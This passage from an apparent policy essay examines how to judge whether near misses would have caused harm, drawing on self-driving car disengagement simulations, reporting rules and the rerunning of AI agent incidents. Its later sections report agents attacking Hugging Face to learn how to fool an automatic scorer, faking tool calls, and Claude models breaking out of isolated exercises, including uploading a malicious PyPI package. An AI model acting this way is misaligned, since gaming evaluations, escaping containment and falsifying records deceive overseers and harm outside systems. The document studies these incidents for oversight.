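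Statistics alone rarely determine the probability of necessity (PN) exactly. Let *s* be the share of events with the intervention that end safely, and *t* the share of events without it that end safely. If nothing else differs between the two groups, PN lies between (*s* − *t*)/*s* and (1 − *t*)/*s*, where a lower bound below 0 is replaced by 0 and an upper bound above 1 is replaced by 1.

Suppose 80 of 100 events with an intervention end safely, and only 50 of the 100 would have done so without it. If interventions never cause harm, they rescued 30 of the 80, so PN is 37.5%. But a test driver who grabs the wheel can also cause a crash. If the interventions caused all 20 harmful endings, then the 50 events that would otherwise have gone wrong are all among the 80 safe ones, and PN is 62.5%. The same data therefore support both classifications under a 50% threshold.

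A developer's ordinary logs are even less informative. Tian and Pearl show that if the people intervening chose when to do so, PN could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the counts of what happened with and without an intervention. Experiments that withhold the intervention, for example on a test track, can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that even incomplete knowledge of how the system works can narrow it too.

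Courts face the same problem when they ask whether an exposure caused someone's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubled the risk. A risk more than doubled guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) above 50%, provided nothing else explains the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people.

PN fits the question about this particular event better, but it can depend on assumptions that no experiment can check. The formula is the safer starting point for a reporting rule, because another analyst can in principle test its predictions. The rule can then require the developer to list any later evidence, such as the rear camera footage, and say how it changes the result.

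### Harm compared with what?

Asking what would have happened without an intervention requires specifying what would have taken its place, and researchers who define harm mathematically disagree about what that should be. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default action that the analyst specifies. If *U* measures how well off a person ends up, the harm is the expected value, given what actually happened, of max(0, *U* under the default − *U* in fact). They consider the question "was this harmful?" ambiguous until someone specifies the default.

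*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone who ends up below that level if taking that action rather than some alternative caused the worse outcome.

The two definitions give different numbers for the same patients. Suppose a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

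Richens and colleagues take "no treatment" as the default. On that basis, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16% for the first treatment and 20% for the second. The first figure is above zero because they also compare the treatments with each other, and most of the patients who die after the first would have lived on the second. The second figure includes everyone the second treatment kills, even those the disease would have killed anyway.

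Beckers and colleagues object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply approval. They also object that the rival definition compares each patient's outcome with that of the best treatment for that patient, even though medical trials normally compare a drug with a placebo. I find their reply about defaults mostly convincing for near misses, where a rule can name one baseline, such as a test driver who never takes over.

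But somebody has to choose the baseline, and a developer may choose one that suits it. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The car is designed to allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert its driver, Bob. Instead it steers into the safety fence, which injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more. Bob compares it with an alert, after which he says he would have steered around the obstacle. They disagree because they are considering different alternatives, so whoever chooses which alternatives count largely decides the case.

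The natural baseline is sometimes a person working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts harm from an AI decision aid only when the human expert would have been right without it.

Changing the baseline from case to case causes a different problem. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a hypothetical example with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis: no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics. Judged by how many patients each option leaves worse off, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average outcomes instead. They are writing about choosing treatments, not classifying past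 events, but a similar problem could arise when an agency ranks near misses by seriousness, so the agency should keep to one baseline.

### Layers of safeguards

Suppose an AI agent tries to send customer records to an outside server, and a filter stops it. The developer also has a network block behind the filter and a human reviewer behind the block. The developer asks what would have happened without the filter, finds that the network block would have stopped the transfer, and classifies the event as harmless. A month later the filter fails and the network block stops the agent. The developer asks what would have happened without the block, finds that the reviewer would have noticed, and again classifies the event as harmless. Under this method, an event counts as a near miss only if the last safeguard is the one that stops it.

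Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. Their solution is to hold some facts fixed, in this case that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so it counts as harm.

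The same method works on the filter. The network block did not in fact stop anything, and if the analyst holds that fixed and removes the filter, the records leak. But this overcorrects, since everything a filter ever catches becomes a near miss. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection with a drowning soldier whose officer does not attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if he doesn't. Holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot makes the officer's choice count as harmful, although the soldier would have died either way.

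The nuclear industry has a more practical answer, which the NRC's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), calls the "Failure Memory Approach". The analyst treats whatever failed in the event as failed, and assumes that anything that worked or wasn't tested could fail at its normal rate. This applies to people as well. If a worker shut down a leaking pump before it broke, the analyst includes the chance that the worker would have arrived too late.

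Suppose each of the agent's three safeguards independently fails one time in ten. If the filter stopped the agent, the probability that all three would have failed was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the filter and the network block failed and the reviewer stopped it, the probability was 10%, because only the reviewer still had to fail. Neither event did any harm, but harm was a hundred times more likely in the second. A 50% threshold would miss both events, and nuclear regulators use thresholds far below that.

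Aviation has a rougher version. ICAO's guidance describes a method that scores each event from 1 to 2,500 by combining the most credible accident outcome with the effectiveness of the remaining barriers. The UK Ministry of Defence reserves its "High" rating mainly for events with few or no barriers left, and tells reporters not to allow for luck. ICAO acknowledges that judging the barriers is partly subjective, that an organisation must first build a model of its barriers, and that the method assumes accidents unfold as a linear sequence.

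Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The NRC tells its analysts to check this, especially where people are involved, because people find it hard to abandon a first impression. In the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve path stayed open despite new warning signs and the arrival of different staff. An agent that disguises the customer records well enough to get them past the filter may get them past the other safeguards too. If the network block and the reviewer each fail half the time once the safeguard before them has failed, the chance of a leak rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. A developer that relies on the lower figure should have to show that its safeguards are independent.

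## How self-driving car companies answer it by simulation

For more than ten years, companies that test self-driving cars have been judging whether near misses would have caused harm. By 2015, Google was simulating what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. Google's car project, now called Waymo, has since published its method and a full year of results, in enough detail to show where the company's own choices affect the answer.

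### California's takeover reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, the times when the automated mode was switched off. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements that followed a detected technical failure and those where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take control immediately.

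The words about safe operation contain a counterfactual, because safety required the driver to take over only if leaving the software in charge would have been unsafe. The rule gave no method or threshold for deciding whether it would have been, so each company applied its own.

Waymo and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagree about how much the rule covered. Schwall and colleagues use "disengagement" for any time the automated mode is switched off, and note that California's term is narrower, limited to certain safety-relevant cases. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the agency abolished the rule, describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. The wording of the rule supports Waymo, because a driver who switches the system off at the end of a shift has not detected a failure and is not doing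 it because safety requires it.

The DMV may have been describing what companies actually sent in. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, reviewed the reports for 2016 in Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017). He found that Cruise, another developer, had left out the unplanned disengagements it was supposed to report and had labelled most of its disengagements "planned", which meant they did not belong in the report.

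The first year's figures varied widely. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands*, Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles, or one every 1.4 miles. Google reported 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Tesla reported none and did not say how far its cars had driven. Google's software was probably much better, and the companies drove on different roads, but they also differed on when a takeover was necessary. Templeton points out that companies tell test drivers to take over if they have any doubts, and that drivers differ in what they count as a doubt.

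According to Templeton, Google replayed disengagements in simulation to find out what would probably have happened if the driver had done nothing. It treated an event as a real incident if the car would have touched something. Google's first report is usually quoted as giving 13 such contacts in 341 disengagements, or about one in 26.

Google used the simulations to add information to its report. It still reported all 341 disengagements to the state, so anyone who doubted its count of 13 prevented collisions could see how many events it had judged harmless. If the law had required companies to report only takeovers that prevented a collision, Google would have left out the other 328 on the basis of the same simulations.

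### From a takeover to a simulated contact

The 2020 study by Schwall and colleagues covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area with trained operators in 2019, and another 65,000 miles they drove there with nobody behind the wheel from 2019 to September 2020. For each disengagement, Waymo loaded a simulator with the recorded sensor data and the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, then let the self-driving software continue driving in the simulation.

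The simulator then compared the car's new path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlapped, Waymo recorded no contact.

An overlap did not prove that there would have been a collision, because the other people in the recording were reacting to what the operator did. In the plastic bag case, the driver behind had no reason to brake once the test driver pressed the accelerator, so that driver's recorded path would run through the test car if it had kept braking. Where paths overlapped, Waymo therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with movements from a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, the person brakes, swerves or does both after a response time, within the limits of what a person can manage. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different surprises, such as a car ahead braking or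 someone emerging from behind an obstruction.

If the paths still met, Waymo counted a simulated contact and graded it by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. The grades run from S0, where nobody should be hurt, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. Waymo graded only the first impact because it is hard to model where cars go after they collide. Crash records suggest that leaving out later impacts rarely matters. In 95% of fatal collisions between vehicles in areas like this one, either there was no second impact or it was no worse than the first.

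The behaviour models are used only after the simulator has found an overlap, so they can remove a contact from the list but cannot add one. Suppose an operator swerves to the right, and a cyclist who was about to cross sees this and stops. In the simulation, the software drives straight on, but the cyclist still stops as recorded. Their paths never cross, so the analysis ends there. Without the swerve, however, the cyclist might have kept going into the path of the car.

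### What Waymo found

Waymo's cars touched something 20 times during this period, and 27 more disengagements would have ended in contact, according to the simulations. In two of the 20, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the simulations showed that the collision would otherwise have been somewhat worse. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

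| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

The actual contacts alone would have given a misleading picture. Most were rear-end collisions, usually with another driver hitting a Waymo car that had stopped or was slowing down, which an operator can do little to prevent. Operators were much better at avoiding cars that crossed their path, so nearly all the angled collisions appear only in the simulations. This is a good reason to study near misses, since a car without an operator would have had no one to take over in those situations.

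Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, including the worst one. Another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and in the simulation the software braked just before the junction but slowed the car by only 12 mph before impact. Schwall and colleagues put this close to the boundary between S1 and S2. Their finding that no event would have caused severe injuries therefore depends on a simulated collision, and might have been different if the simulated speed had been slightly higher.

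Waymo also judged that mistakes by other people at least partly caused nearly all the contacts, including all eight of the most severe. Those people might well disagree. In four of the simulated collisions, for instance, a Waymo car turned right across a driver who was trying to pass it on that side, and that driver might describe the event differently.

No contact followed in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The other 27 were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California, under the narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 11,017 miles in 2018. The roads and years differ, and routine events presumably account for most of the gap. But someone at the company had to decide which events were routine, and the DMV received reports only of the others.

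With a total that large, the simulations need to be very accurate about the events they clear. If they wrongly cleared one disengagement in a thousand, they would have missed about 27 contacts, as many as they found. The real error rate, which Schwall and colleagues don't estimate, may be far lower, because many disengagements happen with nothing near the car.

### Where the answer depends on Waymo

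Waymo built its behaviour models on published research and fitted them to data on real collisions and near-collisions, but the models are proprietary, so outsiders can't run them. Schwall and colleagues invite other researchers to review the events and draw their own conclusions. Those researchers can check that the table adds up, which it does, and question the descriptions, but they can't test whether assuming that drivers react a quarter of a second later would raise the number of simulated contacts from 29 to 40.

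Each model also gives only one response to a given situation. Waymo considers a wide range of human behaviour when it develops its software, but it published results based on a single response "for transparency and simplicity". This can distort the total number of collisions. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers, 30% of drivers would have failed to avoid a collision. The expected total is about 30, but a model based on one typical driver would produce none. If the chance were 70% each time, the same model would produce 100 collisions instead of about 70. Cautious test drivers probably take over much more often when the chance of a collision is low than when it is high, in which case using a single response would make the total too low.

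Waymo's analysts can also set the models aside, as they did for the wrong-way driver in Arizona, whose behaviour seems to have justified it. The same discretion would let a less scrupulous company assume an unusually alert driver whenever that would prevent a simulated crash.

The result also depends on which software the simulation runs. Waymo replayed each event with the version that was running in the car at the time. Schwall and colleagues considered using the latest version potentially misleading, because engineers had used those same disengagements to improve the software. They were right, because a company that replays old events on new software will find fewer near misses and can truthfully report that its current cars would have handled those events safely.

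Waymo used its simulations for engineering before it used them for publicity. When a simulation reveals a weakness, engineers use it to develop a fix and add the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. That use gives a company good reason to be honest with itself. Waymo had a less impartial reason for publishing the results, which according to Schwall and colleagues was to encourage public confidence in self-driving cars. Still, the simulations more than doubled the number of contacts in the paper, and a company concerned only with its image would have left out the simulated ones.

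The paper acknowledges that its 6.1 million miles are too few to conclude much about severe crashes, which are rare. It also acknowledges that its totals include contacts at under 2 mph that no driver would report to the police, so comparing those totals with official crash rates would make Waymo look worse than it is.

Waymo has used similar methods to answer the opposite question, whether its software would have prevented harm that did occur. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

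Here a favourable assumption directly improves Waymo's record. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from police reports, produced one outcome for each simulation and did not model the uncertainty in the reconstructions or the software's performance. The 82% is 32 of 39 simulations, so a few different outcomes would change it noticeably.

Templeton thought it would be worthwhile to make every company report the incidents that would have caused accidents. But companies would need a good simulator to do this, and he thought "it's hard for the law to demand this of everybody". He disliked most of the federal guidelines of the time but was interested in one rule, under which companies were to provide their sensor logs for any incident. He thought this would let independent parties compare events and possibly simulate them.

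### What California requires now

The California DMV began drafting new regulations in 2024, and its formal proposal in April 2025 kept disengagement reports. Companies objected that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, so the number of disengagements has little to do with safety. By December the agency supported replacing the reports, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The final regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, abolished them.

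The companies' objection to counting takeovers had merit, because a count penalizes a company for telling its drivers to be careful and rewards easy routes. Waymo argued in its post on the 2018 figures that disengagements in unfamiliar conditions are "actually a good thing", because they reveal problems that engineers can fix. The California DMV had also warned, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", though people compared companies anyway. Waymo still used the counts when they looked good. Its *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presented a fall from 341 reportable disengagements to 124 as a "marked improvement".

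The old reports also covered a shrinking share of the driving. They applied only to testing, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that companies with a permit for commercial service did not have to file them. A driverless car also has no test driver whose takeover could be simulated. Waymo's study included only 65,000 driverless miles, while the company drove 61.5 million miles in California under its commercial permit between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper.

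Three new reports, each with a different trigger, replace the disengagement report. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gave companies 120 days after the regulations took effect to start filing them.

California requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably, "irrespective of the results of simulations" about what would have followed. A company therefore can't leave out a failure because a replay shows that the car would have stopped safely. California doesn't accept the kind of judgment Waymo made in Arizona as a reason for not reporting.

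Companies must report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. These events, called immobilizations, can be identified without a simulation. The state previously learned of them from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper.

The hard-braking report applies during testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. It covers any occasion when the automated system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. A study cited in the Assembly's paper found that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, so unexpected braking is worth monitoring. The DMV set these thresholds to exclude harmless manoeuvres, and a computer can apply them to the logs without anyone deciding what the driver behind would have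 done.

Companies still have to decide what counts as a system failure and whether the test driver was responding to one. A frozen computer is clearly a malfunction, but it is less clear whether software has malfunctioned if it misjudges a motorcycle's speed while all its parts are working. The definition includes situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which could cover this error, but a company could argue that its software just made a poor decision. It is just as hard to establish why the driver took over, because someone who grabs the wheel when a gap looks too small may not know that a sensor had failed a second earlier.

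In its braking reports, a company must name the type of object that its system perceived, but it doesn't have to say whether the object was there. If the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a pedestrian. The DMV narrowed this requirement after manufacturers complained that identifying the real object would take people too long.

The new triggers also leave out some of the most useful near misses. If the wrong-way encounter had happened in California, Waymo would almost certainly have had to report it under the old rule, because safety required the operator to take over, but probably would not under the new rules. There was no system failure, because the software detected the other car and, in the simulation, braked correctly. The car was not stuck. And if the operator took over before the software had braked hard for half a second, there was no braking event.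 The same is true of the other four simulated collisions severe enough to set off an airbag, in which another driver failed to give way.

A quick takeover can prevent a report. In the plastic bag case, the test driver cancelled the braking after 0.3 seconds, which was too short to meet the braking threshold. If she had been slower, the car would have met it, and on a road with a high enough speed limit the company would have had to report the event.

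This loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because the old rule gave the DMV only a list of takeovers with a short account of each. It did not require a company to identify the takeovers that had prevented a collision, and Google worked that out for itself. A better replacement would have still required companies to report safety-related takeovers and let them attach simulations as evidence, but not let them use those simulations to remove an event from the list. The DMV can ask for more information about an event only if it knows the event happened.

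### The federal crash reports

The federal government avoids the counterfactual by requiring reports only of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its road safety regulator, issued a standing order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, and in May 2026 the agency was seeking to extend it.

A company must report a crash if its automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The report is due within five days if the crash meets certain criteria, such as a death, someone going to hospital or an airbag going off. NHTSA requires monthly reports of other crashes involving fully automated systems. California now requires companies to send it the same reports, and will still do so even if the federal order is withdrawn.

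Because of the 30-second window, the duty to report under the order doesn't depend on what would have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over. If the car crashes two seconds after the driver takes over, the company must report it, even if it argues that the software would have avoided the collision or that the driver caused it. The company can make that argument after reporting the crash.

Companies reported 927 crashes under the order in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the Assembly's paper. Some reports may be missing, even though a crash is a definite event. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order but criticized the new version for no longer requiring some reports and doing little about companies that fail to file the rest.

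The order does not cover a takeover that prevents a crash. A rule limited to crashes could have covered at most 20 of the 47 contacts in Waymo's study, because only those 20 actually happened, and it would have missed 14 of the 15 angled collisions.

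## Keeping the evidence and rerunning the analysis

Outsiders can't run the models behind Waymo's 29 simulated contacts. Checking a count like that requires access to some of the company's materials, and how much access depends on the kind of mistake the checker is looking for.

### Three strengths of reproduction

The easiest check is to repeat the developer's computation with its own tools. In the plastic bag case, an analyst would load the company's log into the company's simulator, keep its assumed median reaction time of 0.9 seconds and see whether the answer is still 65%. A different answer suggests a mistake in carrying out the analysis, such as replaying the wrong version of the software. Getting 65% again would confirm that the company did the calculation it described, but wouldn't test whether 0.9 seconds was a good guess.

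An independent analyst can test the guess by taking the same log and making her own estimate of how quickly drivers react. If her median is 0.7 seconds, she gets a 33% chance of contact. She may not be right, but the regulator now knows that the classification depends on reaction time and can ask about it. Both analysts still rely on the same log, though, so an error in it could make both of them wrong. If the rear sensor recorded 12 metres when the gap was really 10, the driver behind had only 0.67 seconds to react, and the chance of contact was 84% on the company's own assumptions.

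Reconstruction starts from raw records, such as camera footage, and works out what happened without relying on the developer's summary. It can catch a misread sensor or a mistaken account of events. In July 2026, for example, Arnold and Llerena described OpenAI's agents as breaking into Hugging Face for the answers to a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, inferred a different motive after spending six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

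The transcripts used in this reconstruction also had gaps. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. There was far too much for the three of them to read, so they gave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They aren't confident they would have noticed if the agents had lied to them.

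Even complete footage can't show how the driver behind would have reacted to a car that kept braking. A reconstruction therefore still needs a model to estimate that reaction, and for a disputed event a regulator would want both the footage and the model.

A company can reach a different verdict by reanalyzing the same records. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. On 30 July the company described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. By September, after closer reading and many reruns, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and ignored considerable evidence. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what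 they wrote.

### What to keep

A developer can't know which of these checks somebody will want, so it has to keep enough for all of them.

| | Self-driving car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system received | Raw sensor data | System prompt, user's prompts, web pages, tool outputs |
| What it did | Position, direction, speed, acceleration, commands to the brakes and steering | Reasoning text, replies, calls to tools |
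| Version | Software running at the time | Exact model, the code around it, randomness settings and seeds |
| Surroundings | Movements of other road users, state of the road | State of each tool before, during and after use |
| Intervention | When the test driver acted, what she did and why | Who or what stopped the agent, when, and what it was about to do |
| Analysis | Simulator, behaviour models and their settings | Rerun code, simulated tools, rules for counting a run as harmful |

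Most of the agent column comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper proposes that the incident report include the model version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. The developer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

Their framework has no separate entry for a person stepping in. For a near miss, a record of the intervention is the most important line in the table, because without it nobody knows where to restart the agent. If an automatic filter blocks an action, the logs should show it, but an engineer who closes the session may leave no record of why.

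Current reporting omits nearly all of this. Ezell and colleagues note that the public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and contain no activity logs, system details or tool information. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. An outsider can't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. An analyst would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs to determine whether a second safeguard would have caught the leak.

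Companies often delete such records quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also report that some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. But a near miss can go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Those records came from Anthropic's own testing, but a customer's session on the 30-day schedule would have been deleted months earlier.

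Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records for a limited period by default, and longer for investigations and for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. A rule could also require the developer to preserve the record whenever a filter or a person stops an agent from doing something.

The developer also has to keep the record where the agent can't change it. At least 96 of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that better ones would have been harder to spot. When OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator rights on the computers that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered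 the messages, but they can't rule it out.

### Why agents are harder to rerun

Waymo could replay a takeover by feeding recorded sensor data to the same software. But two runs of an AI agent from the same point can end differently. Saving the random seeds helps, but a counterfactual run continues past the point where somebody stopped the original, and no log contains the replies the agent would have received after that point.

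The analyst often can't get those replies from the real systems either. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and PyPI removed it within an hour. PyPI has changed since then, and a rerun against the real site might repeat the attack. For its longer reruns, Anthropic had another Claude model write the outside systems' responses, and the company admits these can't perfectly reproduce the originals.

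Companies also retire models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, closing it to its own researchers and to Wijk and colleagues. That was sensible security, but it left only transcripts to study. Rerunning an incident with a substitute model can give a very different result. When Anthropic restarted the PyPI incident from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. Reruns therefore need the original model, just as Waymo's replays needed the original software.

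A model may also behave better or worse if it detects a test, so an analyst can't assume in advance which way the error runs. The usual worry is that it will behave better, which would make a near miss look harmless. Anthropic's results suggest that it can also behave worse. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs of a simulated hacking exercise. In its written reasoning for every one of those harmful runs, it treated either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. They were fake, so the 82% may be a poor guide to what the model would do to a system it believed was real.

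### Forty reruns

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's cloud storage. It starts to list a customer's only backups for deletion, and an engineer stops it. The developer restores the saved state from just before the engineer stepped in and reruns the agent from there 40 times without her intervention. It deletes the backups in 12 runs, or 30%.

Forty runs is a small sample, so the true rate could be some way from 30%. One standard 95% interval includes every rate *p* for which

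|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

The solutions run from about 18% to about 45%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the event fails a "more likely than not" test, but above 10%, so it passes a 10% test. If the threshold were 40%, the developer would need more runs to tell whether the event passes.

Anthropic did something similar with an unreleased research model that had broken into an outside system during another of the exercises. The model stopped without anyone intervening, after writing that it recognized a real company. Anthropic reran it from that point for up to 10 actions at a time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original ending may have been lucky.

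However, 10 actions is a short horizon. If each further stretch of 10 had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the model, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and how much more harm would have followed depends on this.

The results also depend on where the reruns start. From one point in the PyPI transcript, Mythos 5 went outside its permitted environment in roughly 74 to 89% of reruns, depending on what evidence Anthropic showed it. From a point nine actions later, it did so in about 45%. A developer with a 50% threshold could therefore get either classification by choosing where to restart.

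The interval in the backup example measures only how much the result might vary if the developer ran the same agent in the same simulated environment another 40 times. Suppose the simulated storage service accepts every deletion, but the real one would have refused three out of four. The true rate is then 7.5%, and the event fails even the 10% test. With 400 runs and 120 deletions, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 35%, making the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

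Anthropic is most confident in results that compare one condition with another, and advises more caution about absolute rates that depend on a single automated grader. But applying a threshold requires an absolute rate. The developer can still rerun the agent in several versions of the environment, including one where the storage service refuses most deletions, and report the full range of results. If the classification changes between versions, knowing how the real service behaved would help the adjudicator much more than another 400 runs.

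### Checking confidential evidence

Much of this evidence is unsuitable for publication. Logs contain users' private messages, and a detailed record of a break-in could help someone repeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions commercially sensitive material, such as information about computing power and training.

The developer can let outside analysts work with the evidence without releasing it. Ezell and colleagues suggest access on the company's premises, or special interfaces that let investigators examine a model more deeply than customers can. OpenAI used its premises for the Hugging Face investigation. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Under this arrangement, six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal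 AI Tools* (2026).

Outside analysts then have confidential information to protect. In February, METR (2026) described sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and using codenames for unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and, two months later, had tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, and it classified both events as near misses.

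Secure access lets a few people check the evidence, but everyone else still has to trust them. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, though their private report had over 100. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could disclose this and describe what was missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A review like that can find weak arguments, but it isn't even a weak reproduction of the analysis.

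Access by invitation can also affect how investigators report their findings. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right to the records wouldn't depend on such invitations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She took part in the OpenAI investigation, so she knows the alternative to transparency well. She writes mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Secure access is better suited to the much narrower question of whether one agent would have deleted one customer's backups, provided the regulator can publish the question, the method and the interval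 even if the logs stay private.

A developer can also show that it didn't choose its method after seeing the results. Before running anything, it writes a plan that states the restart point, the number of runs, what counts as harm and the threshold. It then computes a hash of the plan, a short string that changes if anyone alters a word, and sends the hash to the regulator, which records the time. Nobody can feasibly recover the plan from the hash, but when the developer later shows the plan to an analyst, she can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan is the same.

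This matters because there are usually several defensible ways to set up a rerun. If each of five set-ups independently has a 20% chance of making a real near miss look harmless, a developer that tries them all has a 67% chance of finding at least one that does. The hash can't prove that the developer hadn't tried all five in private first. A regulator could prevent most of this by setting the plan for each common type of event before the event happens.

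## Choosing who decides

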